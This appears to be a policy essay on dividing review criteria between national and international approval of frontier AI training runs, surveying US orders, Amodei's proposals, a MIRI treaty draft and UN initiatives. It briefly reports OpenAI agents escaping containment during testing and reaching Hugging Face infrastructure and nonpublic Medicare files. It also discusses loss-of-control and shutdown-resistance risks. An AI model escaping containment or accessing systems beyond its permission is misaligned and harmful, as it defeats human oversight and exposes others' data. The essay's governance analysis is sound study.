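# Dividing review criteria between national and international approval of frontier AI

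## What two-key approval is and what a reviewer may be asked to judge

Under two-key approval, an activity may start only if two separate authorities each approve it. Each authority's power to approve or refuse is its "key". Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would apply this rule to training the most capable models. One key would go to the home state, meaning the state with jurisdiction over the developer or the data center. The other would go to a new international agency that states would create by treaty.

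The activity under review is a frontier training run, which trains a model at or near the highest level of capability. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers, called weights, using very large amounts of data until the network can do useful work. Legislators usually identify frontier runs by how much computation they use. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

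Suppose a company in state A wants to start such a run in a data center in state A. It applies to A's regulator and to the international body. If both say yes, the run starts. If either says no, the run does not start, and the other's approval cannot rescue it. (Were the company to rent its data center in state B, both A and B could claim to be the home state, and the treaty would have to settle which of them holds the national key.)

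The second key can stop a run that state A wants, but it can never force state A to allow a run it opposes. Adding a ground for refusal to either reviewer's list therefore either reduces the number of runs that go ahead or leaves it unchanged. Suppose each reviewer, judging the same risk independently, wrongly passes one dangerous run in ten and wrongly refuses one harmless run in ten. Together they would pass only one dangerous run in a hundred, but they would refuse nineteen harmless runs in a hundred. Real reviewers would read much the same test results and make some of the same mistakes, so both effects would be smaller in practice.

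### Who decides, on which criteria, and with what force

Calls for "an FDA for AI" (the US medicines regulator) or "an IAEA for AI" (the International Atomic Energy Agency) tend to combine three choices that treaty negotiators would have to make separately.

One question is who decides. A ministry, an independent commission or an international agency could make the decision, and a government-licensed private laboratory could do the testing without deciding. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, considered placing a licensing office in the US Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency. He argued that wherever the office sat, it would need technical staff, money and, perhaps above all, speed to succeed.

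Another question is which criteria apply. A review criterion is a question that a reviewer may ask about an application, and a ground of refusal is a reason the law accepts for refusing one. A criterion need not be a ground of refusal. For example, a regulator might collect and publish a developer's forecast of job losses but have no power to refuse the run because of it. A treaty with a narrow mandate would list the only grounds on which the international body may refuse an application or set conditions. A reserved matter is a criterion that only the home state may judge.

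A reviewer's finding may be advice, a condition, a delay or a veto, and it may take effect at different stages. Smith divides the making of a frontier model into three stages (assembling the hardware, training and deployment) and points out that a law could require a licence at each. In his illustration, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centers, OpenAI would need one to train a model in them, and OpenAI would need another to release the result. If review happened only at deployment, a rival state could steal a model from a badly secured cluster before anyone had applied to release it. Two-key approval in the strict sense requires that the national and international reviewers each have a binding power to refuse before training begins. Most current proposals for the international level fall well short of that.

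### The criteria

A reviewer of a frontier training run might ask about any of the following.

- Biological and chemical weapons: could the model give someone real help in making or spreading a pathogen or a toxic agent?
- Offensive cyber capability: could it find and exploit software flaws, or carry an attack through, with little human help?
- Loss of control: might it act outside its limits or evade correction, during training or afterwards?
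- Automated AI research: could it do so much of the work of building its successors that people no longer direct the process?
- Theft of model weights: could a foreign state, a criminal group or an insider copy the trained model?
- Chip and model exports: would the project put controlled chips, or access to the model, into hands that the home state's law excludes?
- Staff clearance: who may work on the model or enter the data center, and who has vetted them?
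- Effects on jobs: how many workers might the model displace, and what does the developer owe them?
- Consumer protection and privacy: does the developer handle personal data lawfully and describe the product honestly?
- Permitted content: what may the model write, draw or say under the law of the place where people use it?

The timing of a review limits what the reviewer can know. When a company applies to train a model, an inspector can check where the chips are, who holds a pass and how the company guards its weights. Nobody can test the model for dangerous capabilities, because it does not exist yet. Smith called the science of AI evaluation very much in its infancy and noted that even leading developers find new capabilities after training and deployment, so he wanted tests at regular intervals during the training run. Approval before training relies on a forecast of what the model will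 be able to do, and a sensible approval would include conditions for stopping the run.

A reviewer who looks only at commercial release can come too late. In July 2026, during an evaluation, OpenAI's agents escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. An OpenAI agent also got into nonpublic files on an Australian Medicare statistics portal. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, these cases and a similar one at Anthropic all occurred during testing, before the systems reached customers.

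The criteria also differ in who bears the harm. Pathogens can cross borders, so weapons assistance could plausibly create both catastrophic risk (mass death, damage on a national scale or larger, or losing control of an AI system) and a cross-border externality, meaning harm or cost that an activity in one state imposes on people in others. A misleading subscription offer normally creates neither. Model-weight security, exports and staff clearance are harder to classify, because a home state regards them as matters of its own security, but a theft could endanger everyone.

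### Review as it stood on 4 December 2026

No international body could approve or refuse a training run on that date. The most discussed national arrangement was American and formally voluntary.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3, as Reddy describes it in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, instructs the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, then to design a framework through which developers may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies. The benchmark covers one of the ten criteria above. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the order authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, treats this clause as the most important in the text. According to an analysis in Just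 Security, compulsory permits would have required either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress.

Observers disagree about how voluntary the system is in practice. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes the order as a timid measure that followed the failure of a licensing idea from Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues instead that the order set up "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and the Center for American Progress likewise calls the framework voluntary in name only. Both cite the government's later actions. In June it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic switched both off for all users for 18 days. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley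 and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the reversal on 1 July. The Foundation adds that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small set of US companies at the government's request.

CSIS is right about the text of the order, and the critics are right that a company would be unwise to ignore a request from a government that also holds export-control powers. But those powers come from other laws with different criteria, so the June episode is weak evidence that the United States has a licensing system in the ordinary sense, with known questions and a known way to answer them.

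The framework does little to settle the matter. The agencies completed it in August, and according to the Center for American Progress it covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", a threshold that rises as the field advances. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the government had still not released the document in mid-October. He also asked whether the framework precludes sharing models with foreign governments, since an international reviewer would need some access to them. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* relays reports that officials told CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, to stop making its model evaluations public, which also suggests that an international reviewer's access may be limited.

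The European Union's AI Act and California law impose binding duties on frontier developers, but neither requires a regulator's approval before a training run. Congress could change the situation in the United States from January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) put the Democratic majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, but say the shape of any AI legislation is unclear. The FRONTIER Act already raises the problem of dividing criteria within the United States. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would bar states from imposing their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

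On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which 22 leaders signed, though the United States and China did not. It asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The power to convene states is much weaker than the power to refuse an application. Five days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention, modelled on the International Telecommunication Union for technical standards and the IAEA for verification. Biometric Update reports that 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration in support by 23 November.

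Around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter on 13 October. They want an international body to set containment standards for models with advanced cyber capabilities and keep a registry of significant security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which summarizes Reuters. They also want developers to keep frontier models cut off from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. The letter thus proposes who should act and some criteria, but in that account it does not ask for a power to refuse a training run. A few days earlier, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient for risks from rogue systems.

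On 24 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a globally inclusive framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The General Assembly had scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December to build support ahead of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. It was still undecided whether any resulting body would have its own enforcement powers.

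### What Amodei's principles would let a national regulator block

A proposal for US law includes a far stronger refusal power. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 30 November, outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better successors without human guidance), and pacing the frontier. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and would be subject to these rules. In June he had asked for a power to block or reverse the release of unsafe models, following the example of the US aviation regulator. The November proposal also covers training and use inside the company.

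Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test and audit for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national-security risks. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could stop commercial release, internal deployment or training, subject to a defined administrative process. That list comes from Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column that summarizes the provisions in detail. Parekh's more neutral *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) also describes the power as covering both releases and internal training, and adds that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

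Pacing the frontier would instead let a regulator block a model because safeguards were missing, without having to show that the model presented an imminent danger. A qualified agency (Amodei names CAISI) would set capability thresholds and attach safety and security requirements to each. It could then block the training or deployment of a model that crosses a threshold "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as the essay is quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

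Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. The agency could lengthen the wait substantially. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself.

Together, these powers cover the first five criteria on the list above. They cover weight theft because auditors would simulate cyberattacks to test how well a company protects its model, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*. The stated grounds do not include jobs, consumer protection or permitted content. Amodei considers export controls important but treats them as a separate policy toward China. The category "other national-security risks" is loose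 enough that a determined regulator could fit a great deal under it.

Critics doubt that the blocking powers would have much effect. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports mandatory assessments but expects that a company would game them if it wanted to, and asks who would decide what a report must contain. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, wants a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, while Amodei considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". It matters more for the division of criteria that the blocking powers belong to a national government. Amodei recommends coordinating with China on safety, but his five principles don't include a second, international approval.

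People hold three views on what an international approval body should judge if states created one. Some would give it a narrow mandate over catastrophic and cross-border risks, some would give it a wider one, and some would leave every criterion to the home state. They disagree about whether a treaty can define catastrophic and cross-border risk tightly enough, and whether narrow grounds prevent pretextual refusals, in which a reviewer cites a permitted ground but has another purpose, such as holding back a rival. They also disagree about how to handle overlap, where both reviewers may judge the same fact or risk, and conflict, where the reviewers reach opposite decisions or impose conditions that no developer could meet at the same time.

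## The case for limiting the international body to catastrophic and cross-border risks

OpenAI, a company that the international body would regulate, made an early case for a narrow mandate in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI dramatically more capable than even human-level general AI. An international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely developers deployed their models and how they secured them.

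Altman and his co-authors wanted the agency to focus on "reducing existential risk and not issues that should be left to individual countries". Their only example of a national issue was what an AI may say. Existential risk usually means human extinction or a permanent collapse, so their scope is narrower than the catastrophic and cross-border risks that a treaty might list. They also wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to build models below the threshold without licences or audits.

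These powers fall short of strict two-key approval because they do not cover approving the start of a training run. The essay did suggest a collective agreement, backed by the new organization, to limit how fast frontier capability could grow each year.

OpenAI still wants shared limits on dangerous capabilities, but its recent statements do not ask for an international agency. In September, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, used *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* to call for mandatory safety rules in US law and for "compatible international approaches" to measuring capabilities, managing risk, preserving human control and deciding when development should slow or stop. He also endorsed a California bill to protect children who use companion chatbots, which fits the idea that consumer protection belongs to domestic lawmakers.

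In a post of 30 November, OpenAI proposed two principles for common standards among developers. One is an evolving limit on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. The other is that developers should show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The company suggests perplexity as the main yardstick. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. OpenAI would judge the first threshold mainly by monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. The post says society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but does not name an institution to make that decision.

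A developer has a commercial interest in a short list of grounds for refusing its projects, but the narrow view also has supporters with no such interest. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would ban the largest training runs. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Their draft, too, leaves speech, labor and consumer law alone.

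### Harm that crosses a border

The narrow view rests on the principle that other states may claim a say in a training run only where its harm could reach them. If a model trained in state A helps cause an outbreak in state B, the victims had no vote in choosing A's regulator and no way to influence it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by independent experts, notes that an AI system may cause harm outside the country where developers built or trained it.

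International law already contains a duty that fits this principle. The Trail Smelter arbitration between the United States and Canada concerned fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged crops and timber in Washington State. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, when the case is of "serious consequence" and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. The tribunal awarded compensation and limited the smelter's emissions but let it stay open. The tribunal's authority came from a convention that both governments had signed.

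The International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists that drafts and codifies international law, turned the duty to prevent cross-border harm into a procedure in its 2001 articles on transboundary harm from hazardous activities. The articles cover activities that international law permits but that risk causing significant harm abroad. The state where the activity takes place must require its own prior authorization and assess the risk before deciding whether to grant it. If the assessment shows a risk of significant cross-border harm, that state must notify the states likely to be affected, send them the relevant information, and wait up to six months for their replies before it decides. The states then consult on preventive measures and look for a solution that balances their interests fairly.

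If the states cannot agree, the state of origin may still authorize the activity, but it must take the other states' interests into account. The Commission's commentary explains that a different rule would in effect give those states a veto. An arbitral tribunal reached a similar result in 1957, when Spain objected to a French plan to divert water from Lake Lanoux for hydroelectric power. The tribunal found that France had to consult Spain in good faith and weigh its interests but did not need Spain's consent.

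Two definitions in the 2001 articles support limiting the international body to catastrophic and cross-border risks. "Risk" includes a low probability of disastrous harm, so a government could not escape the duty by arguing that an AI catastrophe is unlikely. The harm must also come through the activity's physical consequences, which would include an engineered pathogen but not jobs lost to cheaper foreign software. A cyberattack that shuts down a hospital is harder to classify. However, the articles also let the state of origin withhold data vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets. For a frontier model, that exception could cover most of what a foreign government would want to see.

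The articles never became a treaty, but the underlying duty has since gained legal support. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice held, in an advisory opinion on climate change, that customary law (binding practice that needs no treaty) obliges states to prevent significant harm to the climate system. Each state must act with due diligence, and one that fails to regulate private emitters can itself be in breach. A lawyer could argue by analogy that a government must supervise AI companies whose models might cause mass death abroad. The analogy is untested, because the opinion concerned environmental harm. The court also left every decision about permits with the state concerned.

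Applied to a training run, the duty would require the home state to assess the run, warn other states, share what it could, listen to objections and impose sensible safeguards. The home state would then decide alone. The duty therefore strongly supports national review and gives other states a claim to be heard, but by itself it does not support requiring international approval as well.

The best argument for requiring international as well as national approval is that some harms cannot be repaired. In the Trail smelter case, Canada could pay for damaged crops, and a tribunal could then adjust the smelter's output. Nobody could compensate the victims of an extinction, and a government that profits from a training run is a poor judge of how much risk foreigners should bear. Scher and his co-authors rely on this argument when they write that "an ASI breakout by anyone, anywhere, cannot be allowed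 to happen even once" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). It gives states a good reason to create a veto by treaty, but only for harms that no one could undo. The case for an international veto is weaker for criteria further removed from such harms.

### Four reasons for states to act together

*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) sets out four factors that give states an incentive to govern an AI issue together. Cross-border externalities, such as harm to other countries, are only the first. The second is regulatory arbitrage, in which firms relocate to avoid stricter rules, so a careful state loses the company and still faces the danger. The third is uneven governance capacity, which means that some governments lack the staff, money or equipment to regulate well. The fourth is interoperability, the need for national rules to work together,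 because incompatible standards can split markets or make safety measures less effective.

The authors applied these factors to nine policy areas in the governance of data, computing power and models. They found strong benefits from international action in five:

- oversight of companies that provide computing power
- content provenance, meaning records of where a text, image or video came from
- model evaluations
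- incident monitoring
- risk management protocols

The benefits of internationalization were lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance (where training data came from), chip distribution and bias mitigation. The Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by an institute that collaborated on the paper, suggests governing those four areas nationally or with less international involvement.

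Much of this fits the narrow view. Evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management are the core work of a body that looks for catastrophic risks, while privacy and bias are weaker candidates. But content provenance scores well, although few people would expect an unlabelled video to cause a catastrophe, and chip distribution scores poorly, although the MIRI draft depends on an international body knowing where the chips are. Dividing catastrophic from ordinary risks would reverse both results, leaving provenance to national regulators and giving chip distribution to the international body.

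Externalities and regulatory arbitrage can be serious in a catastrophic case, since a company might move a dangerous training run to whichever state has the loosest review. Uneven capacity and incompatible rules cause problems well beyond catastrophic risks. A government without enough specialists may struggle to enforce privacy law, and two incompatible testing rules can obstruct trade in a harmless product. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that poor internet service, scarce computing power and a lack of training keep some groups from benefiting from AI, and that developers may be unwilling to export to countries whose rules are inconsistent or unsuitable.

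A supporter of the narrow mandate can accept all of this. A state with no evaluators needs training, equipment and shared test results, and it gains none of them when an international body blocks a run in another country. Companies facing incompatible standards need common ones, which states can negotiate without giving anyone a veto. Dennis and her co-authors asked where cooperation brings benefits, not where an outside body should be able to refuse an application. Their results support broad international cooperation on AI and are compatible with requiring international approval in only a small part of that work.

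### Questions on which states may reasonably differ

The second argument is that questions of speech, labor and consumer protection often have no single right answer for an international body to enforce. Holocaust denial, for example, is a crime in Germany but is generally protected by the US Constitution. Countries also disagree about how much notice an employer owes a worker and which advertising claims need proof. National courts and voters can revise these choices, whereas a treaty body would fix one choice for every country or, more likely, spend years without agreeing on one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists similar drawbacks of coordination: less sovereignty, less regulatory experimentation, long negotiations among countries with different values, and less freedom to adapt rules to local conditions.

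After a model is trained, each state can still regulate how companies sell and operate it on its own territory. Germany can require a developer to block certain outputs for German users while the same model answers differently in Texas. If the international body refused to allow the training run, users in both places would lose the model, including people whose law permits what it does. National rules are therefore better suited than international approval to content and most consumer matters.

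Labor fits less neatly. A government can set rules for layoffs at home, but it cannot easily shield its call centers from foreign competitors that use a model it would have refused. Small states may also have trouble enforcing consumer law against a very large company. These are real cross-border effects, and a treaty that used the words "cross-border harm" without a threshold of severity could let all of them in. (Whether a treaty can set such a threshold precisely is a separate problem.)

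In OpenAI's 2023 essay, Altman and his co-authors left individual countries to decide what an AI may say, but they also wrote that people around the world should democratically decide on "the bounds and defaults for AI systems". They admitted that they did not know how to design a mechanism for that.

The argument from reasonable disagreement also cannot justify the narrow view on its own, because governments disagree about catastrophic risk too. One may accept a small chance of disaster for the sake of growth or military advantage, and another may refuse it. If reasonable disagreement were enough to keep a matter under national control, the international body would have nothing left to judge. The narrow view also needs the argument about harm, that a state's limited right to take risks with its own citizens' interests does not extend to the lives of people in other countries.

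### A narrow subject with strong powers

An international body with a short list of concerns can still be powerful. The MIRI draft, published in November 2025, would grant very large powers for the single aim of preventing superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

The draft prohibits training runs that use more than 10^24 operations. The state must report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations before they start and submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the computation. Below 10^22, developers need no permission. The ban begins at one hundredth of the 10^26 threshold in the FRONTIER Act, and supervision begins at one ten-thousandth. By the authors' count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the prohibited level by mid-2025. The draft would forbid further training of those models above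 10^23 operations.

Scher and his co-authors would put the treaty under an Executive Council, whose initial members would be the United States and China, and a Coalition Technical Body that does the daily work. For runs between the two thresholds, they come close to two-key approval. One American and one Chinese inspector must be present at the facility, and each must approve the run in writing before training begins. Either may withhold approval or demand changes. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and can order a pause if it finds worrying capabilities or behavior.

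For a run in Texas, this resembles the arrangement in the previous section, except that China gives the second approval directly. In France, neither inspector would represent the home state, so both approvals required by the treaty would come from foreign governments. French authorities could still forbid the run under French law.

The draft directs inspectors to check that the code uses only approved training methods, and it makes inadequate access to data a reason for denial, but it does not limit refusals to those grounds. An agreement can therefore have a narrow purpose without restricting inspectors to a closed list of grounds, which leaves room for pretextual refusals.

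The powers extend beyond training. States would have to place any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in facilities open to monitoring. The technical body would track chip sales, and transfers of chip-making equipment would need the Council's unanimous consent. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also describes controls on research into better training methods and chips. If a state or company seemed to be trying to build superintelligence, other members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, carry out limited cyber or military attacks on its facilities.

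Scher and his co-authors say they centralize "only those few functions which must be centralized", and they include limits on research for a technical reason. They estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year, so a fixed threshold on training would soon let dangerous models through. Limits on research in turn require some way of checking what researchers do. The treaty therefore affects chip exports and scientific freedom, which governments guard closely, even though it addresses only one risk.

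Even the limit to a single purpose might not last. The drafters suggest that world leaders may also want solutions to unemployment, concentration of power and geopolitical instability before lifting the restrictions. If so, governments deciding whether to end the ban would consider issues that the body excludes when deciding whether to allow a training run.

### What a small technical staff can judge

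The third argument is that a narrower remit would make the body more competent. Few people can test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid, or whether it could evade its operators' control. A body that focused on those questions could recruit specialists, use similar tests on every application and build a record that outsiders could check. If it also had to judge employment effects and advertising in dozens of legal systems, it would need a much larger staff and take longer over each decision. Smith stresses technical staff and speed for a national licensing office, and both would matter at least as much for an international one.

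The existing proposals support only part of this. The MIRI drafters chose to count operations because a small team can do it. They would rather limit training by what the resulting model could do, but before a run, reviewers can only forecast that. Perplexity is appealing for a similar reason, since developers can measure it and compare the results. But it indicates general ability, so a reviewer would still need other tests to learn whether a model could design a toxin or resist shutdown. OpenAI accepts that interpreting any shared standard will require some judgment.

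A short list of risks does not guarantee a small organization. The technical body MIRI proposes would have seven divisions, including ones for tracking chips, checking how owners use them and controlling research. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities under a treaty with a fairly narrow subject. An agency's size depends more on how much it has to verify than on how many grounds it has for refusing approval. The competence argument for a narrow remit is stronger when it concerns the quality of decisions, because a panel of biologists and security engineers has no special authority on what a displaced worker deserves.

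### Whether states would sign a shorter list sooner

The last argument is that a narrow remit is easier to negotiate, because every extra criterion gives some government another reason to stay out. A state that fears foreign control of its media will not let an outside body review permitted content, and a state with weak labor law will not accept foreign judgments about jobs. Rivals' interests overlap most on preventing mass death, even if they do not trust each other or share a political system.

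Arms control offers some support for a narrow mandate. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has 191 parties, despite their deep disagreements on other matters. The negotiators of the 1963 test ban reached agreement by leaving out the hardest item, underground nuclear explosions, which governments had difficulty detecting. But the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which covers a single activity, opened for signature in 1996 and has not entered into force three decades later. Several of the states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.

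The MIRI draft is a similar warning, because it has only one purpose and still concedes that the political will to adopt it does not exist. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so neither government has much reason to move first. A government would probably worry more about foreign inspectors in its data centers and a rival's power to stop its projects than about the number of risks the draft covers. Shortening the list of criteria removes some objections to international approval, but it leaves the objection to requiring that approval at all.

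MIRI therefore proposes a gradual approach. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open channels between senior officials, exchange information about their most consequential systems and notify each other before major training runs. Binding limits and tests of verification methods would come only after these steps. The notification step closely resembles what is already expected of states under the International Law Commission's articles when their activities endanger others, and it doesn't require either government to accept a veto.

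Whether a country signs may also depend on what the treaty offers. The nuclear treaty's preamble affirms that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all parties, and Scher and his co-authors suggest attracting members with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A country with no frontier developer has no training runs to protect from a veto, so it may care more about access to AI, or about the effects of foreign models on its workers, than about keeping the list of international criteria short.

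## The case for a wider international mandate

Most countries have no frontier developer and may never receive an application for a training run, but their citizens will use models trained elsewhere, compete with them for work and sometimes suffer harm from them. Supporters of a wider mandate think an international body that reviewed only catastrophic risks would ignore most of what worries these countries.

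A poll for *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, gives some support to the case for a wider mandate. In May 2024 it asked 348 experts from 68 countries which harms might become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. Of these experts, 78% were concerned about damage to the integrity of information, such as disinformation, and 74% about inequality, including the concentration of wealth and power. Fewer than half were concerned about AI systems acting autonomously in unintended ways, the category that included loss of human control.

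A narrow mandate would therefore give priority to a risk that these experts ranked near the bottom. But 72% worried about malicious use by criminals and terrorists, which a narrow mandate would partly cover. Nobody asked the experts which harms needed an international reviewer. They also answered two years before OpenAI's agents escaped containment, and the 18-month horizon favored harms already under way over rare disasters.

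### What the broad proposals ask for

The Advisory Body, a group of experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General, recommended a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network and a fund to help poorer countries, a framework for training data, and a small UN office to support them. It considered recommending an international AI agency but decided against it because it found little support among governments for "an expensive new organization".

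Its members did list what a later agency might do: set safety standards, investigate incidents, verify compliance with international obligations, coordinate emergency responses, and monitor systems that might "threaten international peace and security, or cause grave breaches of human rights". The list does not include approving training runs. The mention of human rights goes beyond catastrophe, but it covers only "grave" breaches. The developments that might justify creating the agency are also close to the narrow view's concerns: uncontrollable systems, systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence.

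António Guterres went somewhat further at a summit in Barbados in November, when he called for a global framework "backed by independent and credible oversight" (*UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, The Times of Israel, 2026). His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation (*UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, HeadTopics).

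China's program is broader and concentrates on development. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity". The plan's main subjects include infrastructure, data quality and security, sustainability and the digital divide, according to *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) from ANSI, the US standards institute. China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The organization's stated aim is to "promote international cooperation and global governance on AI", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Neither the plan nor the organization's stated aims include a power to refuse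 a training run.

Much of this program would discourage refusals. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that the day after the signing, President Xi Jinping opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI and offered developing countries 5,000 places in training courses and seminars. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a largely Chinese study that proposes a UN-centered system, criticizes export controls as zero-sum thinking. An organization built on these ideas would press home states to share technology, but a second key would only let it stop projects.

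The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organization separate from the EU, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties must keep activities throughout an AI system's life cycle "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". Each party must assess risks and consider whether to ban or suspend particular uses. A conference of the parties can discuss how governments apply the convention and can make recommendations, but national authorities decide about particular systems. The convention also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most training runs would probably fall within that exclusion.

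None of the three proposes an international veto over training, so anyone who wants to let the international body refuse approval on the grounds of jobs or human rights would have to extend their arguments to cover one.

### Jobs and economic power

Suppose a company in Ohio replaces a contractor's staff in Manila with a model trained in Texas. The Philippines cannot regulate that use, because it happens in the United States, and a treaty body limited to catastrophe would have no reason to consider the lost jobs. The Advisory Body reproduces a list of AI's risks for emerging markets from the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm. One is that the traditional route to growth through exports may become obsolete.

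Defenders of the narrow view usually reply that such harms come from using a model rather than training it, so the importing state can regulate that use. That argument works for a Philippine bank that wants to dismiss its own tellers, but not for the contractor, whose customers are abroad.

A veto is still a poor remedy. Countries often lose export markets to new machinery without gaining a right to forbid it, and refusing the model would also hurt people it would have helped, some of them in the Philippines. A reviewer also could not forecast the losses with much confidence before training. In 2024 the Advisory Body cited research by the International Labour Organization and others suggesting that AI would assist more workers than it displaced in the foreseeable future, but that forecast predates today's agents. Money for retraining would address the losses more directly, but that money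 is also uncertain. Guterres has proposed a fund for AI skills and equipment with an initial target of about $3 billion, but the Barbados summit's declaration named no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*.

Economic power also crosses borders. Guterres calls AI "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind" and says power is moving from states to a few companies and people, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. In 2024 the Advisory Body found that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country.

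The objection to a wider veto is stronger for concentration. Refusing a challenger's new training run could protect the current leader, which would keep the models it had already trained. Almost every applicant would be a large company or have one behind it, so a government could cite concentration to block nearly any rival's project. The Advisory Body treats competition policy as a matter for national and regional authorities, but a competition authority in Nairobi cannot break up a company in California.

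### States that hold no key

If a country has no developer and no large data center, another country's government always decides the matters reserved for national approval. The Advisory Body examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries, all of them rich, had joined every one, while 118 countries had joined none. Its members warned that leaving governance to a few developers and their host countries would impose AI's effects on most people "without their having any say". Guterres said in Shanghai, "Every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

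Attendance has improved since then. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never taken part in an AI debate. However, joining a discussion does not give a country a vote on whether a training run is approved.

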